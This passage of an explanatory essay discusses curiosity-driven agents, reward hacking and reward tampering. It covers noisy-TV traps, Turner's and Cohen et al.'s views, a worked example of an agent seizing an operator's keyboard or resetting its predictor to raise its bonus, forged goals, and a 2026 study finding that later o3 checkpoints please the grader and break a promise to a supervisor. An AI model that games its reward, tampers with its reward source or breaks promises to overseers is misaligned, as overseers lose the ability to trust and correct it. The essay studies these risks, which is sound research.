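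Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a similar effect with sequences that were noisy but learnable. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. When they moved on, both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went. People may therefore use both signals, and rely more on novelty when, as in the image experiment, they cannot tell whether they are improving. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to calculate learning progress, so studies may be measuring different things under the same name.

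### From people to artificial agents

These experiments show that people can spend a lot of time on noise when they choose to trigger it and have some reason to think it might be worthwhile. They don't show that people would watch static, because the random region contained 50 recognisable images. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare visiting this region to changing channels or scrolling through an endless feed of videos. The comparison with a feed is only an analogy, since a feed isn't limited to a fixed set of 50 videos and no condition in the experiment resembled one.

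The results are of little use for predicting whether a particular artificial agent will get stuck. The models fitted to people keep a separate record for every image, but an agent that learns from pixels has to generalise between images, and much of the trouble with noisy televisions comes from how it generalises. People also made only hundreds of clicks, whereas the game-playing agents trained on millions of frames. Some of the simulated agents in the image experiment never left the random region, and the researchers stopped them after 3,000 clicks in a round.

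The designers of an artificial agent know exactly what its bonus is, because they wrote the formula. Researchers have to infer a person's bonus, if there is one, from the person's choices, and people may stay for reasons that none of the four models includes, such as enjoying the pictures. The time the 4-franc group spent in the random region was wasted by the standard of francs earned, but if they enjoyed it, it was not counterfeit utility by their own standards.

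## Whether curious agents seek reward or seek a goal

An agent in front of a television may be maximising its bonus, or it may only have a habit that the bonus reinforced, and knowing the bonus formula doesn't settle which. Omohundro's claim that rational agents refuse counterfeit utility is relevant to a maximiser but has very little bearing on an agent with only a habit.

### Whose utility is counterfeit

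Omohundro's chess robot turns down a high score that involves no chess, while the curious agent watching a noisy TV accepts a high score that involves no learning. The agent's behavior looks like the inverse of what Omohundro predicted because this comparison judges the robot by its own utility function and the agent by its designers' intentions.

An example with invented figures lets us judge each agent by its own standard. An agent has 100 steps in a maze. It can explore ten new rooms, press a television's remote control, or overwrite the number in its memory that stores its total bonus. Each new room yields a total prediction error of 2 before it becomes familiar.

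| What the agent does | Rooms it learns to predict | Total prediction error | Number in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores ten rooms | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Presses the remote | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Overwrites the number | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent whose utility is the number of rooms it can predict will explore. If its utility is its total prediction error, it will press the remote, because static is real utility for that agent. It won't overwrite the number in memory that records the total, because overwriting produces no errors, just as the chess robot leaves its register alone. If its utility is the number in memory itself, it will overwrite that number, as Omohundro's register-maximiser would.

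All three agents do what Omohundro's argument predicts, so the noisy TV doesn't refute it. A counterexample would be an agent that wanted to understand the maze, could predict that the television would teach it nothing, and pressed the remote anyway. The maze and video-game experiments didn't test an agent like that. Training pushed their agents towards a higher bonus, and the agents couldn't reach the memory that stored it, so pressing the remote was the best option whether an agent's utility was the error or the stored number.

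Ring and Orseau give a simpler example of the same mismatch. Designers who want a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot will soon discover that it can do both by turning in circles. Ring and Orseau write of agents that find such shortcuts, "From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job." The robot is doing what it is rewarded for, so its reward is counterfeit only by the designers' standard.

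Designers therefore cannot expect better reasoning to stop an agent that maximises prediction error from watching static. Its watching is not a failure of reasoning, and a more capable agent with the same objective will find the television sooner.

### Habits that reward leaves behind

The argument so far has assumed that the agent maximises something, but most of the agents caught by noisy TVs follow a policy and never compare the consequences of different actions. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes such agents without becoming their goal. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which Burda and colleagues used to train their curious agents.

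A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ after each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

Here G is the return that followed action a on screen x, b is the return the agent usually gets there, and α is the size of the adjustment. If the return was better than usual, the action becomes more likely on similar screens.

Suppose an agent in front of a television is equally likely to press the remote, for a return of 1, or to walk away, for a return of 0.2. The average return is 0.6. With a single parameter for pressing and α = 1, one press raises the probability of pressing from 50% to 55%. Walking away once has the same effect, because its return is below average. After many adjustments, the agent presses almost every time.

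The bonus enters the training update only as a multiplier. The policy's input is the screen, so the policy can learn to press the remote without representing the bonus. The agents with random network distillation also had a second output that estimated their future bonus, but it only helped adjust the policy during training and played no part in choosing actions. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes goals as success metrics from goals as target states. The bonus is clearly a success metric for these agents, but their behaviour at the television doesn't show that a high bonus is also their target state.

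Turner illustrates the argument with a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training reinforces whatever computations led the robot to do this, and those are probably about rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it has no particular reason to press the button. It can also predict that doing so would train it to stop cleaning up, so it will leave the button alone. From here Turner's argument is the same as Omohundro's, except that the goal comes from training instead of a designer's utility function.

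Turner also considers a robot that happens to press the button early in training, and he accepts that training would then make it press the button more often. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. But in the noisy-TV experiments, pressing the remote was one of the agent's five actions from the first step, so an agent acting at random would press it about one time in five. The noisy-TV result is therefore consistent with Turner's view, and it shows that a simple agent can become stuck on a source of reward without wanting reward.

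Turner's account doesn't fit agents that plan with an explicit score. The small knowledge-seeking agents that Aslanides and his colleagues built choose each action by the utility of the futures they simulate. When the surprisal-seeking version stares at a noisy tile, it is literally maximising surprisal. Turner accepts that AIXI, the ideal agent these are modelled on, explicitly maximises reward, but he doubts that training real systems by reinforcement learning produces anything like it.

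### Agents that model the source of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, expect advanced agents to take control of how their reward is provided, which Turner thinks unlikely. They analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Designers send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that the designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because a reward arrived every time the world was satisfactory. The agent then has an incentive to control the reward.

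*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) explains why such an agent would want to test the idea. In its example, an operator judges the agent's work and types its reward on a keyboard. The agent considers two models of the world, one in which reward depends on whether the work satisfies the operator and one in which reward is whatever number someone enters on the keyboard. If the agent seized the keyboard, it would find out which model was right and could act accordingly.

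Some invented numbers show how little suspicion this takes. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by honest work and has 1,000 steps left, so honest work is worth 500. It could spend one step entering its own reward. If the keyboard model is right, it earns 1 at every step from then on, for a total of 1,000. If the model is wrong, it earns nothing on that step and goes back to work, for a total of 499.5. With p as the probability of the keyboard model, the test is worthwhile when

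$$1000\,p + 499.5\,(1-p) > 500, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 0.001$$

A suspicion of about 0.1% is enough, but only because a failed test loses one step. If the operator would switch the agent off for trying, failure would be worth nothing and p would have to exceed 0.5. The argument depends heavily on whether the agent can find a reversible experiment that loses little reward. The paper's remedy is an agent that values each option by the worst plausible model. That agent values the keyboard at no more than its worth under the model in which the operator is displeased, so it keeps working.

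A curious agent that reasons this way could use the television to test what its reward is for. In the corridors, a bonus for learning and a bonus for prediction error would behave in nearly the same way. At the television, a bonus for learning should fade, while a bonus for prediction error should stay high. If the bonus had not faded after a hundred presses, the agent would correctly conclude that it earns reward for prediction error.

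Cohen et al. and Turner mainly disagree about whether training produces an agent that plans for reward. The noisy-TV experiments can't settle this, because a reward-planner and an agent with a reinforced habit would both stay at the screen. Observing an agent that could reach its own reward machinery would give better evidence, but that would still be ambiguous. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might want control of its reward button to prevent training from changing its values. Such an agent would seize the button to protect a goal it already had, not to get reward.

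Turner names two conditions that might weaken his argument. If an agent trains on many different tasks, tracking reward may be the only strategy that helps with all of them. Language models also learn a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, and he said he had not yet analysed that case.

### Repairs and the measuring device

Fixes for the noisy-TV problem differ in how closely they tie the bonus to learning. Random network distillation replaces the prediction problem with one that involves no chance. Ensemble disagreement and noise estimates keep the original problem but remove the part of the error that randomness causes. Information gain makes the bonus nearly match learning, provided the agent's hypotheses include one that correctly describes the world.

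These methods can all make static less rewarding, but an agent that maximises the bonus might find another way to raise it. The network that computes the bonus is the agent's measuring device, and none of the experiments let an agent alter it. If an agent using random network distillation had an extra action that reset its predictor to untrained weights, it could make every familiar screen unfamiliar again and so raise its bonus.

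Suppose a room gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit and half as much on each later one, and that visiting a room or resetting the predictor takes one step. The agent could reset its predictor, tour ten rooms it already knows, and repeat, collecting 10 every 11 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 90. Exploring all 24 rooms of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* would be worth at most 48, because no room can give more than 2 in total. So even without noise, the agent does better by repeatedly forgetting ten rooms than by discovering the whole level.

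| Bonus | What the repair changes | What a reset would do |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | What the agent has to predict | Familiar screens pay again |
| Ensemble disagreement | Pays nothing for noise once the models agree | The models disagree again, even in familiar rooms |
| Noise estimate | Subtracts the noise the agent expects | Errors return, and noise may pay until the estimate recovers |
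| Learning progress | Pays for falls in error | A penalty, then payment for relearning |
| Bayesian surprise | Pays for changes in belief | Forgetting and relearning both pay |
| Reduction in uncertainty | Pays for being more certain | The loss and the recovery cancel |

Rewarding learning progress partly deters resets. If a reset raises the error in a room from 0.1 to 8, the bonus there is log 0.1 − log 8 = −4.38. Relearning the room then earns +4.38 in total, so the agent gains nothing overall. But the agent takes this penalty only in the places it visits straight after the reset. In rooms it returns to later, it could earn the bonus for relearning without the earlier loss.

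Bayesian surprise and reduction in uncertainty are equal on average when an agent learns from observations, but they differ when a reset erases what it learned. Suppose an agent has 100 hypotheses and is 99% sure of one, with the rest of its belief spread evenly. A reset makes all 100 equally likely again. If the agent compares its beliefs before and after each step, forgetting produces 6.5 bits of Bayesian surprise, and relearning the same fact produces another 6.5. Under the measure that Orseau and colleagues chose for their agent, forgetting is a loss of 6.5 bits and relearning is a gain of 6.5, so the two cancel.

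That agent's total score is the uncertainty it starts with minus the uncertainty it ends with. Wiping its memory near the end would reduce its score, so it has a reason to protect its beliefs. Ring and Orseau similarly concluded that their knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as designed in a world that can rewrite its code, though they expect the threat to make it more timid. The other bonuses in the table give an agent either no clear reason to protect its measuring device or a reason to sabotage it.

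Designers could instead change how the agent evaluates its plans. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe current-RF (reward function) optimization, in which the agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now, even if that function would change in those futures. Omohundro gives a similar reason why an agent protects its utility function. Judging plans by the current predictor would remove the incentive to reset it, since rooms familiar to that predictor would earn no reward however often the agent wiped the predictor's memory.

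The principle is hard to apply to curiosity because a curiosity bonus is supposed to change as the agent learns. An agent that judged its plans by its present predictor would overvalue repeat visits, as Shyam and colleagues' agent did. A designer would have to let the bonus fall with learning but not rise with forgetting, or state the goal in terms of the maze itself. An agent whose goal is to know as many rooms as possible by a deadline would refuse the reset without any special rule, because it would have to relearn ten rooms to get back to where it was.

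Protecting the measuring device can also make an agent less curious. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent whose only goal is to keep its original code. Suppose it suspects that one of its actions deletes the code for one step before the world restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it will never try the action again. If the action later becomes harmless or useful, the agent will never find out.

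An agent can learn to press the reset button without understanding its predictor. If a policy happened to press the button early in training, it would get a higher bonus afterwards, and training would reinforce the pressing just as it reinforces watching the television. The agent does need that understanding to refuse the reset, because it has to foresee what it would lose.

### An agent with a goal and no bonus

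Designers can also leave out the bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* examines single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which gives the agent one state to reach and no reward. The agent learns a representation of each state as a list of numbers. Training makes the representation of a state and action resemble those of the states that tend to follow, and the agent picks actions whose representations resemble the goal's.

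The researchers compared this agent with one that received a random network distillation bonus and a reward for reaching the goal. Both had to cross a maze of four rooms, from the top left to the bottom right. In the noisy version, the bottom-left room had an extra coordinate that took a new random value at every step. The agents could not influence this noise, but they could choose whether to enter the room.

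| | SGCRL | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without noise | 98% | 90% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 8% | about 11% |
| Share of the maze covered without noise | 90% | 82% |
| Share of all states covered with noise | 36% | 91% |

The difference in success rates is small, and the averages come from as few as five runs. The agents' movements differed much more, and the two-to-fourfold difference in time spent in the noisy room persisted after the agent with random network distillation had found the goal. The noise added 250 cells to the 121 in the ordinary maze. From the coverage figures, the agent with random network distillation must have visited at least 217 of the added cells, while SGCRL may have visited as few as 13.

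SGCRL still lost about 8% of its success rate, although it received no bonus that noise could raise. The noise probably made the maze harder to represent, much as static lowered the scores of agents without a bonus in the mazes of Savinov and colleagues. If so, part of the other agent's loss had the same cause, and time spent in the room is a better measure of attraction than the drop in success rate.

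SGCRL isn't clearly a goal-seeker in Omohundro's sense. Under an assumption about how well training works, the agent provably behaves as if it were maximising an internal reward, the similarity between each state's representation and the goal's. This similarity is 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Before training, almost every state looks like the goal. States the agent visits without finding the goal gradually lose their similarity to it, so the agent moves on to others.

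This gives the agent a way out of a noisy room, which an agent with a prediction-error bonus lacks. The room becomes less attractive because the goal isn't there, no matter how unpredictable the room remains. When given an imaginary goal that it could never reach, the agent explored the whole maze and ended up wandering at random, with no place more attractive than another.

The researchers then forged the goal by fixing the representations of a patch in the top-right room to match the goal's. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch and often made a detour there even on runs in which it reached the real goal. The agent resembles Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose goal refers only to its observations. Unlike that agent, it could not discover the forgery, because it recognises the goal only by its representation. Hibbard's agents, which calculate utility from a model of the world,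 could in principle notice that the patch was in the wrong room.

The agent can therefore ignore noise and still accept a counterfeit goal. The comparison supports giving agents goals to keep them away from noisy televisions, but it doesn't show that they would reject a counterfeit goal.

### Language models and their graders

Language models provide a more direct test of whether training produces reward-seekers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) reports a way to distinguish a model that does what its users or developers want from one that does what it thinks its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

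To change what the model believes about the grader, they trained two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The programs run identically either way. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would show that the model leans towards the grader. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

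The opposing preferences are necessary because a model told only what the grader wants might infer that users want the same thing. In early experiments with a single preference, this inference made the results useless. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a coding style and concluded that the leadership wanted it too. The researchers used documents instead of telling the model directly what the grader wanted because a capable model may recognise a direct statement as a test.

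*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied its method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The paper also describes a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

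| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, according to the documents, the company's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked better behaved in a test where the grader visibly rewarded honesty.

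The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. In a separate check, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

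This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a policy that represents the source of its reward and acts on its beliefs about that source. It is weaker evidence against Turner, who calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the task, so it does not have to choose between the two. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

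The result bears only indirectly on curiosity bonuses. A language model has read about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so training can reinforce reasoning about them. An agent in a maze usually starts with random weights and sees only pixels, so it has no concept of its predictor and no beliefs about it that a document could change. It also trains in one maze with one television, where the rule "press the button when the screen is in view" works as well as any theory of where the bonus comes from. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to emerge because pleasing the grader increases reward in almost every task. A curious agent would face similar pressure if it trained with the same bonus in thousands of different worlds, because looking for whatever is unpredictable would then work better than remembering any particular television.

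The closest case so far is the language model that Punjwani and Goldblum trained with random network distillation, which began to produce unfamiliar nonsense when every solution could earn the bonus. The model may have had some idea of what a novelty bonus is, but the experiment doesn't show whether it acted on that idea or had just learned that nonsense earned the bonus. The contrastive method could help to find out. Researchers would train one copy on documents in which the bonus rewards unfamiliar wording and another on documents in which it rewards unfamiliar methods of proof, then compare what each copy writes.
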